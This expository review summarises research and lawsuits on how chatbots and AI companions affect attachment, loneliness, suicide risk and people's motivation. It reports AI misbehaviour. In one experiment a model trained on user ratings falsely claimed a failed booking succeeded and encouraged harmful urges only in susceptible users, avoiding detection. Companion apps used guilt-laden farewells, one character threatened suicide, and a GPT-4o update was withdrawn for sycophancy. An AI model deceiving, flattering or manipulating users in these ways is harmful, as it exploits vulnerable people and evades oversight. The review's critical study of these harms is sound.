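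Reports of suicide are harder to interpret. *Influence of Gaming Addiction on Psychosocial Well-Being* lists several young people in Pakistan and India who killed themselves in connection with the game PUBG, some after their parents had restricted or criticised their playing. The family conflict or an existing mental illness may have mattered more than the game, and a brief news story rarely gives enough detail to tell. Someone already in despair may also play heavily because it brings relief. Researchers would need to know about players' mental health before they started playing heavily, and to compare them with similar young people who played less.

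## Chatbots and AI companions

A chatbot has more ways to hold attention than a feed because it writes a new reply to each message instead of selecting from videos and posts that other people have made. A feed might eventually show a lonely man something about loneliness, but if he writes to a chatbot, it will answer at once and ask him to say more. Many chatbots also store details from earlier conversations and tend to agree with their users. Some produce messages that express a need for the user's company.

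An *AI companion* is a chatbot that acts as a friend or partner. Companies such as Replika and Character.AI sell them. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,028 British adults for *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They found that 33% had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, and 4% did so daily. Most had used general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, and only 5% had used a product made for companionship.

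In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults about their romantic relationships with chatbots, and most also shared excerpts from their chats. One woman felt that her companion cared about her because it brought up small details she had mentioned days earlier. She once told it that she gave up easily when things got hard. It replied that retreating protected her from getting hurt and was "actually a very smart thing to do". She came to trust it more and asked for its judgment more often. A friend might have been equally kind, but might also have told her to try again. The chatbot's reply gave her a reason to give up more easily, though the interview doesn't show whether she did.

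Another woman's AI companion asked her every morning whether she really loved it, and she kept reassuring it. A companion can make its user feel responsible for its apparent feelings, which a feed's notifications rarely do.

### Training a model on users' approval

Training a chatbot on people's ratings can make it flatter users even if the company didn't design it to, as with the sycophancy that Shah and colleagues describe. Companies can pay people to rate replies, and can also collect free ratings from users who click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

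*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested how manipulative and deceptive a chatbot could become when trained on user feedback. The researchers started with a small language model from Meta that behaved safely almost all the time. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. The researchers trained the model on the best- and worst-rated conversations, collected new conversations with the retrained model, and repeated the process.

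Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give poor ratings if they heard about the error, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to question whether the trip was a good idea. In another setting, users wanted support for harmful urges such as taking drugs, and the model learned to encourage those urges.

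Many real users would object to such encouragement, so Williams and colleagues then reduced the share of susceptible users to as little as 2%. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and still gave the others appropriate advice. Training would favour this behaviour. Suppose that 98 users in 100 approve only of sensible advice and two approve only of encouragement. A model that advises everyone sensibly gets 98 approvals, one that encourages everyone gets two, and one that tells the users apart and responds to each accordingly gets 100. Anyone who checks a random sample of that last model's conversations will probably see nothing wrong.

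The experiment made the users fairly easy to tell apart. Their descriptions implied that susceptible users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot and that the others made their own decisions. Real people give fainter clues, but a chatbot that stores months of conversation can collect more of them. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often failed to detect the problem. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some settings, but in others the chatbot learned subtler manipulation.

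A commercial product later showed a milder version of the problem. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which had weakened the signal that kept sycophancy in check. This confirmed that real users' approval can push a model towards pleasing them, but it did not show that the model had picked out vulnerable people. Since OpenAI had not wanted that much flattery, the update was closer to misalignment than to a product working as designed.

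### Wanting the AI more and liking it less

Kirk and colleagues tested whether a friendlier chatbot could make people want it more even as they liked it less. They used a *steering vector*, a list of numbers added to a model's internal activity while it processes text. Adding the vector to a version of Meta's Llama made it joke, claim feelings and experiences, talk about itself and show an interest in its relationship with the user. Subtracting the vector made it cold and formal. Unlike a written instruction, the vector kept working when a user asked the model to behave differently.

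The researchers made five versions, from the coldest (−1) through the unaltered model (0) to the warmest (+1), and randomly assigned one to each participant. They also randomised whether people discussed their own feelings and lives or debated British policy, and whether the model had a record of their earlier conversations. Participants talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Of the 2,028 adults who signed up, 1,996 had at least one conversation and 1,820 reached the final session. A separate group of 1,506 people used the model in only one session and answered a survey about a month later.

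The researchers measured liking by asking people after every conversation to rate from 0 to 100 how likeable and how engaging the model was. They measured wanting by asking people once a week how strongly they agreed with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week." They call this *separation distress*. The table compares the two warm versions with the two cold ones.

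| Measure, from 0 to 100 | Warm minus cold, on average | What happened over the month |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How engaging the model was | +7.4 | The warm versions' lead shrank from 11 points to 4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2, which could be chance | The gap stayed about the same |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 | Rose for everyone, faster with the warm versions |
| Feeling understood by and connected to the model | +10.3 | Fell for everyone, faster with the warm versions |
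| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 | The researchers compared answers before and after the month |

The researchers also fitted a trend to each person's ratings. Liking and wanting both rose for 45.2% of participants and both fell for 18.1%. Another 13.8% came to like the model more but want it less. The remaining 23.0% came to want it more but like it less, which Kirk and colleagues describe as a signal of dependency.

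The warm versions made this pattern somewhat more common. For every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more showed it. Together with the paper's odds ratio, this implies a rise from roughly 21% to 25%. The gap was wider between people who discussed politics with a cold version and people who discussed emotional topics with a warm one: roughly 18% compared with 27%, or one extra case for every 11 people.

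About a fifth of the people who talked to a cold, formal model also showed the pattern, so the 23% figure for friendly AI does not mean that friendliness made 23% of people dependent. The four groups are also based only on whether each trend went up or down. Someone whose liking fell from 70 to 69 and whose sadness rose from 20 to 22 would be in the same group as someone whose liking fell sharply and whose sadness tripled. The difference between the warm and cold versions is better evidence than the 23% because participants were randomly assigned to the versions.

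Attachment and appeal both peaked at a moderate warmth setting, about +0.5, and the warmest version put some people off. Among 100 commercial and open models rated on the same scale, the typical 2025 model scored about +0.28, and newer models tended to be warmer than older ones. A company that made its chatbot warmer only to improve users' ratings could therefore move it closer to the setting where attachment peaks without meaning to.

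After a month, the trial found no difference in emotional health, loneliness or social connection between people who had used the warm versions and those who had used the cold ones. People who had discussed emotional topics had slightly worse emotional health than those who had discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. This may be because the political conversations helped. People who had them ended the month in better emotional health than people who had used the model only once, while the emotional group did not differ from the one-time users. This explanation is tentative because the researchers did not randomly assign people between the one-session and four-week studies.

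### Does sadness measure wanting?

In the experiments with rats, researchers measured wanting by what an animal would do to get something, whereas Kirk and colleagues' main measure is a statement about a feeling. A person can be sad that a holiday is over without wanting to go on another. She may be sad because she enjoyed it, and her sadness would then be a sign of liking.

Most of the rise in sadness came in the fourth week, when people were about to lose the model for good. In the first week, they were finished with it only until Monday. Some participants may also have been sad to lose a daily routine or the pay of £12 an hour. These explanations could account for much of the rise in the whole sample, and so for many of the people in the 23.0%. They don't easily explain why sadness rose faster with the warm versions, because everyone had the same pay, routine and end date.

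The study did include one test of behaviour. At the end, participants were told that the servers would shut down, and they could either say goodbye to the model or leave at once. 44% said goodbye, although it took time and earned them nothing extra. They had reported much more separation distress than those who left (65.6 points against 35.9), so answers to the sadness question do predict something people will do. But the warm versions did not produce significantly more goodbyes overall than the cold ones, partly because many people also said goodbye to the coldest model. Some participants may have said goodbye out of politeness.

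A stricter test would make people work or pay to keep using the chatbot. Allcott and colleagues did something similar with phones by offering people money for each hour of use they gave up. In a preliminary study, Kirk and colleagues asked 297 people what they would pay for a month's access, but they had tried several versions only briefly. Asking the same question after four weeks, with real money at stake, would show whether people who liked the model less would still pay for it.

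For now, the trial is good evidence that a warmer chatbot makes people more attached and more interested in AI companionship while its initial appeal fades, and weaker evidence of wanting in Robinson and Berridge's sense. The trial did not measure people's motivation for anything else, so it provides no evidence that they lost it.

### Loneliness and time with other people

A second four-week trial, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), found less. In it, 981 people exchanged over 300,000 messages with a chatbot. The researchers, some from the MIT Media Lab and others from OpenAI, randomly assigned people to use text or one of two voices, and to have personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

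In the revised version of the paper, none of the assigned conditions had a significant effect. People who used the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but they chose how much to use it, so heavier use might have made them lonelier, or lonelier people might have used it more. The trial also can't show whether participants would have been better off without a chatbot, because all of them used one.

Fang et al. and Kirk et al. both found that a chatbot's style made little difference to loneliness over a month. Their results on attachment are harder to reconcile. Kirk et al. had twice as many participants and compared warm chatbots with deliberately cold ones, which may differ more than the text and voice chatbots that Fang et al. compared.

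Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, describes a trial by researchers at the economics network CESifo. Half of 12,365 French adults had personal conversations with chatbots over 28 days, and the other half carried on as usual. The chatbot users enjoyed the conversations, but by the end they were lonelier, less satisfied with life and slightly more depressed than the other group. They also ate more meals alone and spent less time in person with friends and family.

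This last result is the closest these trials come to showing that a chatbot reduces people's motivation to be with others. Louis Fréget, one of the researchers, suggested that some conversations might prolong brooding and leave a person slightly less inclined to go out or call somebody. Using the chatbot may also simply have taken up time. A trial with over 12,000 people can detect very small effects, so the differences may be small. The comparison group did nothing special, so spending a month dwelling on personal problems might have made people feel worse even without a chatbot.

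UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a trial of 296 first-term university students. Each day for two weeks, they either texted a randomly chosen fellow student, chatted with a supportive AI "friend" or wrote a one-sentence journal entry. Only those who texted another student became less lonely, and the chatbot was no more effective than the journal.

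Other studies report that chatbots reduce loneliness. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas et al., 2024) found that people felt less lonely just after talking to a companion, by about as much as after talking to another person. According to Osmonbekov, a New York pilot programme in which nearly 1,000 older adults used an AI chatbot also reported a fall in loneliness. A pilot can't show how much of the change the chatbot caused unless it also follows similar people who don't have one. But an isolated 80-year-old may have far fewer alternatives than a student surrounded by other new students. Nancy Berlinger, a bioethicist, said that a chatbot could not replace the richness of relationships, "but it's not nothing".

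Whether researchers find good or bad results may depend partly on when they ask their questions. Kirk and colleagues also found that the warm versions lifted people's mood right after a conversation by about 2.5 points more than the cold ones. The advantage faded over the month and did not lead to better emotional health. A person who feels better after each conversation may keep returning for that relief and be just as lonely a month later.

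Longer studies have so far been observational. 404 Media describes one that surveyed over 2,000 people every three months for a year and linked more chatbot use with more loneliness.

### What heavy users describe

Researchers who ask ordinary adults to talk to a chatbot for ten minutes are unlikely to learn what happens to someone who talks to one for hours every night. Interviews and online posts include more extreme experiences, but the people in them chose to come forward, so these sources can't be used to estimate how common such experiences are.

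*From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to observing how committed users ordinarily use chatbots. The study examined 114 conversations that 110 adults had donated from Replika and Character.AI, excluding those that were only role-played stories. In 63.2% of the conversations, the user showed at least one behaviour associated with relying too heavily on a chatbot for emotional support, such as repeatedly asking for comfort or leaving personal decisions to it. But only 9.8% of users' messages contained such behaviour, and the researchers found evidence of harm in only 12 conversations (10.5%). They stress that reliance is not the same as harm. The transcripts also show only the harm that users mention. They would not show, for example, that a user had stopped seeing her friends if she never told the chatbot.

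The role a chatbot plays may affect the kind of trouble people describe. Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Frictionless Love*, searched 248,830 Reddit posts and extracted 8,207 interactions with companions. They sorted these into ten roles, including soulmate, coach and guardian, and looked for signs of addiction in what people wrote. Posts about chatbots as romantic partners often described using the companion to change one's mood (38%) or being strongly attached to it (15%). Signs of disruption to relationships and personal goals were more often associated with coaches (25%) and guardians (19%).

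Signs of disruption were more common among people who used a chatbot as a coach than among those who used one as a lover, possibly because people who want a coach are already struggling with their goals and are more likely to notice and write about falling short. The researchers inferred the signs of addiction from posts and did not examine anyone, so these percentages don't show that coaching causes more harm.

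Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, looked specifically for people who thought they were addicted. From 334 Reddit entries they identified three types:

- *escapist roleplay*, in which the user lives in an invented story
- *pseudosocial companion*, in which the chatbot serves as a friend or partner
- *epistemic rabbit hole*, in which the user keeps asking questions in search of knowledge

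In all three types, users could get exactly what they wanted with very little effort, which Shen and colleagues call the "AI Genie" phenomenon. Some users said that their chatbot use conflicted with the rest of their lives and that they relapsed after trying to stop. The types may need different remedies, and finding a substitute activity seemed more promising for escapist roleplay than for the others. The researchers found their sample by searching for words such as "addiction" and "hooked", so they can describe compulsive use but not estimate how common it is. Other researchers doubt that chatbot addiction is a valid category, because they see too little evidence that it impairs people's lives.

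Several of Chen and Hiniker's participants found it hard to leave. One man decided to quit an app but went back because its characters waved and moved their mouths like living people. A woman who tried to break up with a possessive character was frightened when it threatened to kill itself if she left. Another wanted to delete her companion after her exams, but its farewell made her doubt her decision. The same companion had told her it would be good for her to go out and talk to people, but added that she would always have it.

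Chen and Hiniker regard much of this as deceptive design that serves the company's profits. Their participants' chats show what the companions wrote, but not that anyone at the companies intended it. Another user had created the character that threatened suicide, modelling it on a mentally ill character from a book, so the threat may have come from the model imitating that character. A message that Character.AI itself showed to people deleting their accounts is clearer evidence of design. Shen and colleagues quote it as warning users that they would lose "the love that we shared".

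An experiment suggests that companion apps can prolong chats even when people don't enjoy them. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) found that popular apps answered over a third of farewells with appeals to guilt, hints of something the user would miss, or similar tactics. When the researchers imitated these replies in controlled chats, people sent up to 14 times as many messages after saying goodbye. Curiosity and anger explained this better than enjoyment did. The experiment lasted only minutes, but because it measured what people did, it is better evidence than a question about sadness that people can be drawn to keep chatting without enjoying it.

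### The suicide cases

The most serious claims are in lawsuits brought by families of people who died by suicide after long periods of talking to a chatbot. The complaints describe in detail what the families think went wrong, but they give only one side's account, and suicide usually has several causes. These cases can't show how often chatbots contribute to suicide.

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI that October. She alleges that he became deeply attached to one of its characters, saw it as a romantic partner and withdrew from offline activities. She also alleges that the company designed its product to draw children into such relationships and lacked adequate protection for a child who wrote about suicide. Character.AI called the death a tragedy and said it took safety seriously. In court, it argued that the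 US Constitution's protection of free speech covered the chatbot's output.

In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the case proceed. She declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech, and she allowed claims that the app's design was defective. That autumn Character.AI announced that it would bar under-18s from open-ended conversations with its characters. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which had licensed its technology and hired its founders, agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms, so no jury would decide whether the design had contributed to Sewell's death.

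Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI in August, alleging that ChatGPT had become his closest confidant, discouraged him from turning to his family and given him harmful information about suicide. According to their complaint, OpenAI's own software flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm, but the conversations continued. They later added a claim that OpenAI had weakened its rules before his death, instructing the model to continue conversations about suicide that it had previously been told to refuse. In November 2025, seven more lawsuits accused OpenAI of causing serious psychological harm. Four concerned people who had died by suicide.

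OpenAI denies causing Adam's death. It told the court that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times, that he had been at risk before he used it, and that he had broken the terms of use by getting around its safeguards. It attributed any harm partly to his "misuse" of the product, although AI safety researchers do not use that word to describe the actions of a teenager in distress. OpenAI has also acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. At the start of 2026, none of these cases against OpenAI had reached a verdict.

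The allegations combine failures of safeguards with complaints about what the products were built to do.

| Alleged failure | Safeguard or design? |
| --- | --- |
| Character.AI's character acted as a romantic partner to a child | Design, since the product offered such relationships; keeping children out would have been a safeguard |
| Character.AI did not respond adequately when he wrote about suicide | Safeguard |
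| ChatGPT's memory, agreement and apparent empathy made a teenager depend on it | Design |
| ChatGPT gave harmful information in spite of its rules | Safeguard |
| OpenAI's software flagged messages about self-harm, but nobody intervened | Safeguard |
| OpenAI changed its rules so that the model would keep talking | Design, if the allegation is true |

The last allegation is the hardest to judge. A model that refuses to discuss suicide may leave a desperate person feeling rejected, so a company could have good reasons to let the conversation continue. But the same rule could keep someone talking to a chatbot when he needs to talk to a person. The parties dispute whether OpenAI chose the rule for safety or for engagement.

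A chatbot's warmth and memory may also prolong the conversations in which its safeguards weaken. Fixing the safeguards would reduce the risk of a harmful reply, but it would not prevent the attachment that Garcia describes, including her son's withdrawal from the rest of his life.

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had over 800 million weekly users, so that is about 1.2 million people a week. OpenAI estimated that a similar share showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. It warned that such conversations are rare and hard to measure.

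These figures don't show that ChatGPT made anyone suicidal. In US government surveys, about 5% of adults report serious thoughts of suicide in the past year, so any service with hundreds of millions of users will have many such users. OpenAI also reported that an updated model responded as the company wanted in 91% of test conversations about self-harm and suicide, up from 77% for the previous version. Multiplying the remaining 9% by 1.2 million would exaggerate the number of bad responses, because OpenAI chose the test conversations for their difficulty.

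Chatbots may also help some people stay alive. *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (Maples et al., 2024) surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika, and 3% said it had stopped their suicidal thoughts. The survey had no comparison group. It also relied on current users, so it would have missed anyone who had stopped using the app or died because of the harm it did them. Neither this survey nor the lawsuits can show whether chatbots prevent more suicides than they contribute to.

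## Helpful systems that leave people less willing to act

A person can become less willing to make an effort without becoming attached to anything. Someone who asks an assistant to write her weekly report gets it in two minutes instead of two hours, but she may feel no craving for the assistant and get little pleasure from it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a finished report is worth 10 to her and the effort of writing it for two hours subtracts 6, for a net gain of 4. If an assistant can produce an equally good report and using it subtracts only 1, her net gain is 9. Writing the report herself is still better than handing in nothing, but it is now 5 worse than using the assistant. This is true even if she never opens the assistant, because she knows it is there.

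In *Why Put in This Much Effort?*, Tran, Harper and Price (2026) report similar reasoning from 13 engineering students in an introductory programming course. To study motivation, they asked separately whether students expected to succeed, what they valued in the work, and what they gave up for it, including other uses of their time. Students wondered whether programming was a good use of their time and whether the skill would still be useful. They got less satisfaction when AI spared them the struggle, and some of their confidence depended on having it available. Nearly all preferred to learn through effort but felt tempted to take shortcuts. Before asking about motivation, the interviewer showed them a one-minute video of AI writing code, which may have prompted some of these doubts. The study also can't show how common such doubts are, because it had only 13 participants, all volunteers.

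### Skill, opportunity and will

If the woman stops writing reports, she may have lost any of three things:

- *Skill*: she could no longer write a good report if she tried.
- *Opportunity*: her employer has given the reports to software, so she has no chance to write one.
- *Will*: she could write one and has the chance, but she doesn't try.

Of the loss of opportunity, skill and will, only the loss of will is a loss of motivation. People often confuse the three, partly because each can lead to another. Someone without the opportunity to act gets no practice, so her skill declines and she has less reason to expect that trying will work. *AI-Augmented Inquiry and Regulation in Hybrid Systems* (2026) proposes a more direct path to lost motivation, "motivational-affective drift", in which people get used to quick solutions and gradually lower their idea of how much effort is normal. They also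 have fewer experiences of mastering something difficult, which psychologists regard as an important source of motivation.

But people can also lose the opportunity to act and the will to act separately. *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* reports that giving people a passive role in early creative work can make them less satisfied and the work worse. Workers who resent being left out have lost an opportunity, but their resentment suggests that they still want to take part.

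### How satisfying people could narrow their options

Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, argue that an AI system could weaken people precisely by trying to give them what they want. They are mainly concerned with future systems of superhuman intelligence. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People's intentions are not fixed. Biology, society and the technology people interact with all shape them.
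2. People cannot reliably tell when something else has shaped their intentions. We feel in control when events match what we expected, and they can match even if someone has manipulated our choice.
3. An intent-aligned system, meaning one that tries to fulfil a person's intentions, picks the action it expects her to rate most highly.
4. Simple and predictable wishes are easier to satisfy than complex ones, so the system can score better by making her wishes simpler.
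5. Its target includes no penalty for doing so, and she won't penalise a change she hasn't noticed.
6. Her options therefore narrow over time, even if the system makes no errors, tells no lies and doesn't seek power.

They define *agency* roughly as the future availability of worthwhile goals that a person can achieve. They represent it as a sum, F = f(g₁) + f(g₂) + …, where f(g) is how much a goal g contributes to the person's long-term well-being, given their chances of achieving it. A plain sum would let a large gain in one goal hide the loss of another, so when a goal's value has declined, they multiply that value by a weight, ζ.

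Suppose a person has two goals worth 5 each, and an assistant's advice raises one to 9 and lowers the other to 2. The plain sum rises from 10 to 11. If ζ is 0.25, the total is 9 + 0.25 × 2 = 9.5, which is below the original 10, so the advice counts as a loss. Mitelut and colleagues want AI systems to calculate something like this separately from how well they satisfy their users. They don't say how anyone would measure f for a real person.

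### What the simulation does

Mitelut and colleagues illustrate the argument with a simulated person who repeatedly chooses among four actions. In the simplest version, the actions pay 1, 4, 10 and 100 points, with probabilities of 100%, 25%, 10% and 1%, so each is worth 1 point on average. The person chooses at random. An AI watches 10,000 choices and estimates the value of each action using the learning rule described earlier, with a learning rate of 0.1.

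A perfect observer would have no preference among the four actions, but the AI ranked them best 23%, 28%, 31% and 18% of the time. Its estimates fluctuate more for the risky actions. When the 100-point action pays off, its estimated value rises by about 10 and takes about 22 failures to fall back below 1. At this stage the AI is biased but does not influence the person.

In the next version, the value the person places on each action drifts at random, to represent everything else in her life. After 10,000 steps, she still chooses all four actions about equally often. Mitelut and colleagues then add an AI that recommends whichever action it estimates she values most and slightly raises the value she places on that action. This increase is only 1/200 the size of the random changes, yet she ends up choosing a single action almost every time.

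Such a small nudge can matter because nudges in the same direction add up, while random influences mostly cancel out. As a rough illustration, 10,000 random steps of 1 up or down typically leave a value about 100 from where it began, while 10,000 upward nudges of 0.005 add 50. The AI's influence also reinforces itself, because raising an action's value makes the AI more likely to recommend it again. An AI that knew only the person's starting values, and never updated them, still narrowed her choices, but less.

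Mitelut and colleagues' remedy is a hard limit on how far the AI can push the value of any option. With the limit in place, the person keeps choosing among the actions. They call this result trivial, and it is, because the limit forbids the change that caused the problem. A limit for real assistants would be harder to design, and it might also stop them from helping someone lose interest in gambling.

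Mitelut and colleagues write that intent-aligned systems bring about this loss "by design rather than accident", but they say in a footnote that they focus largely on accidental pathways. The two statements are compatible if the accidental pathways are ones where nobody intended the loss, and "by design" means that the loss follows from the system's target rather than from a fault. The system would then be working as designed, judged by the aim of satisfying the person's present wishes.

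### Does optimisation favour changing people?

The simulation doesn't test the most important premise, that a system rewarded for satisfying people will learn to change them. Mitelut and colleagues programmed the nudge themselves instead of letting the AI learn it, so the simulation shows what steady influence could do, but not that an AI would exert it. They nevertheless make the much stronger claim that optimisation will necessarily lead to this outcome.

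Suppose an assistant satisfies its user on 90% of easy requests and 40% of hard ones. If half her requests are hard, it satisfies her 65% of the time. That rate could rise to 80% if she gave up on harder projects until only a fifth of her requests were hard, or if the assistant raised its success on hard requests to 70%. Optimisation favours whichever change is easier to find. And if the company trains the assistant on one reply at a time, the assistant gets no credit for what she asks next month.

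The premise is more plausible for systems whose training rewards approval over long periods, as in Carroll and colleagues' results on recommenders. The experiment by Williams and colleagues, in which a chatbot learned to encourage harmful urges in susceptible users, supports a weaker version. The chatbot learned to identify users who already responded well to harmful encouragement, and nobody tested whether it made other users more like them.

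### Real conversations with Claude

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for a related harm in 1.5 million consumer conversations with the chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers were at Anthropic, which makes Claude. They call a person *disempowered* if her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments are not authentically hers, or her actions don't fit her values. Researchers can rarely tell someone's true values from a conversation, so the team mainly measured the *potential* for such distortion.

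Claude models did the classifying. Over 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of the human ratings on a four-level scale from none to severe, but the two could still have often differed by one level.

| What the researchers looked for | Share of conversations |
| --- | --- |
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% |
| Severe potential to distort value judgments, or to distort actions | Each between 0.01% and 0.1% |
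| Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had acted against her own values | 0.018% |
| Moderate or severe potential of any kind, in talk about relationships and lifestyle | About 8% |
| The same, in talk about software development | Below 1% |

Signs of actual harm are probably undercounted, because a user who regrets following advice may never return to tell the chatbot. Even low rates could affect many people. Sharma and colleagues calculate that if a service had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them would have severe potential to distort beliefs.

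The cases about actions come closest to a loss of will. Some users asked for the exact wording of romantic messages, sent it and came back for the next one, and some asked the AI to "think instead of me". Some heavily dependent users asked whether to shower or eat first. A user who asks this seems to need help with basic self-care, but it isn't clear from the conversation whether Claude had weakened their ability to decide or was helping them through a bad week. The study did not measure motivation, and someone who asks for a hundred romantic messages may be highly motivated to pursue the relationship.

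Sharma and colleagues also examined over 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential, and to those in which they had apparently adopted a false belief. When they had acted on the AI's advice in ways that didn't fit their values, their ratings were well below average, probably because many of these users had expressed regret. A company that trained a chatbot on raw approval ratings could therefore encourage harm that users hadn't recognised.

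Companies often train chatbots with a *preference model*, which predicts which reply people would prefer. Researchers tested one by writing 360 prompts that invited disempowering replies, generating 32 replies to each, and having the model pick the best from larger and larger sets. If the model favoured disempowering replies, their share among its picks should have risen as the sets grew, but it hardly changed. This is evidence against the idea that training on preferences must push towards disempowerment, although the model didn't protect against it either. The test covered only single replies to artificial prompts, so it doesn't show whether months of such replies would change a person.

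### Less interest in the next task

*AI can immediately boost worker productivity* (Braun, 2025) describes four experiments in which Suqing Wu, Yukun Liu and colleagues measured motivation in about 3,500 people. Participants did ordinary office tasks, such as drafting an email or reviewing a subordinate's performance. Some used ChatGPT for one task and then did another alone, while others did both alone. According to Braun, those who had used ChatGPT reported an 11% fall in intrinsic motivation (interest and enjoyment in the work itself) and a 20% rise in boredom.

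The researchers suggested that AI leaves workers feeling disconnected from a task because they aren't fully in charge of the result. That would explain boredom while using AI better than boredom afterwards. Dataconomy's *Is your super helpful generative AI partner secretly making your job boring?* (2025) reports that people felt more in control once they were working alone, just as their interest fell. It seems at least as likely that writing an email unaided feels duller by contrast when you have just watched software write something in seconds. The results don't show how long the boredom lasts. Participants were also only rating how they felt, and a bored employee may still finish her work.

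### Giving up sooner

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) measured behavior in three experiments with 1,222 American adults recruited online. In the first, everyone worked on 12 fraction problems, and a randomly chosen group had a sidebar with GPT-5, which had already been given the answers. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone the same three problems to solve alone. Participants could skip any problem, and neither skipping nor a wrong answer affected their pay.

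In the first experiment, more weak participants may have stayed in the AI group. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the 12 problems, but someone who couldn't do fractions could pass by copying from GPT-5. To fix this, they tested participants in the second experiment before anyone had help. They also gave the comparison group a sidebar and later removed it, in case losing a sidebar was itself discouraging. The third experiment used reading comprehension.

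| Experiment | People analysed | Skipped, after AI / never had AI | Solved, after AI / never had AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fractions | 305 | 20% / 11% | 57% / 74% |
| Fractions, improved design | 585 | 10% / 7% | 71% / 77% |
| Reading | 168 | 8% / 1% | 76% / 89% |

In the larger and better-designed of the two fractions experiments, the difference in skipping could easily be due to chance, though the difference in solving probably wasn't. The reading experiment had a clearer result, but it was small and also counted any answer given within five seconds as a skip.

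How often people skipped problems seemed to depend on how they had used the assistant. In the improved fractions experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, and these people later skipped 13% of problems. Those who had asked for hints skipped 5%, slightly less than the people who never had AI. The groups had done about equally well beforehand, but people chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for answers may have cared less about the task from the start.

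Liu and colleagues treat skipping a problem as a measure of persistence that doesn't depend on ability, since a wrong guess had no penalty. I expect ability to matter anyway, because people have less reason to attempt a problem they don't know how to solve.

The comparison group had also just practised on 12 problems that many in the AI group had handed over to the AI. In the first experiment, the AI group solved roughly 71% of the problems they attempted and the comparison group 83%. Some of the skipping may therefore reflect missed practice rather than a loss of will.

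Liu and colleagues suggest two ways people's will could decline. Quick answers may change people's sense of how long a task should take, so that unaided work feels harder. People who never struggle through a problem may also not learn what they can do. The experiments didn't separate these explanations. Each lasted about 15 minutes and tested people immediately, so nobody knows whether the effect builds up with daily use or is gone by the next morning.

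Surveys can give the opposite impression. In *The impact of generative artificial intelligence on academic development of Chinese students* (2026), 65% of humanities and social science students said that generative AI had increased their motivation to learn, and 13% said it had reduced it. Both findings could be right, since a student may be more eager to study with an assistant that answers her questions but also quicker to give up without it. *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI* (2026) cites a study with similarly mixed results, in which frequent users felt more confident and also became more dependent on the technology.

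### Has the effort gone or only moved?

Tools have always let people stop doing things. Few sailors who use GPS can navigate by the stars, and Sharma and colleagues don't regard that as disempowering, because the sailors don't need the lost skill to see the world accurately or act on their values. On this view, someone who skips a fraction problem after using AI has sensibly decided that fractions are no longer worth her time, and she may have put her effort into something else. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites users who described moving from "doing" to "overseeing". According to *Artificial Intelligence and Employee Innovation*, AI may free time for creative work or raise expectations so far that people work harder.

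This reply is strong against studies that measure only the task the AI took over. It is weaker if people also give up on things AI can't do for them, or if the time they save doesn't go to anything they would choose to do.

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on how people use the time AI saves them. The researchers paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either one day or 14 days, assigned at random, and used software to block more than 30 assistants. Most participants used AI for practical tasks, not for company. People in the 14-day group saw more people in person and became slightly less lonely, by 0.10 standard deviations, with no detectable change in their working hours. If AI had been freeing time for friends, the longer break should have reduced their social life. Some said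 they had asked friends or colleagues questions that they would otherwise have put to AI.

Two weeks after the break ended, the 14-day group also felt more competent and more in charge of their lives, each by 0.18 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 57th. That fits the idea that doing things unaided restores confidence. But only 442 people answered the later survey, the differences had not been significant when the break ended, and participants may have felt proud of completing the break. Equal working hours also don't mean equal effort, since people may have worked harder or achieved less in the same time.

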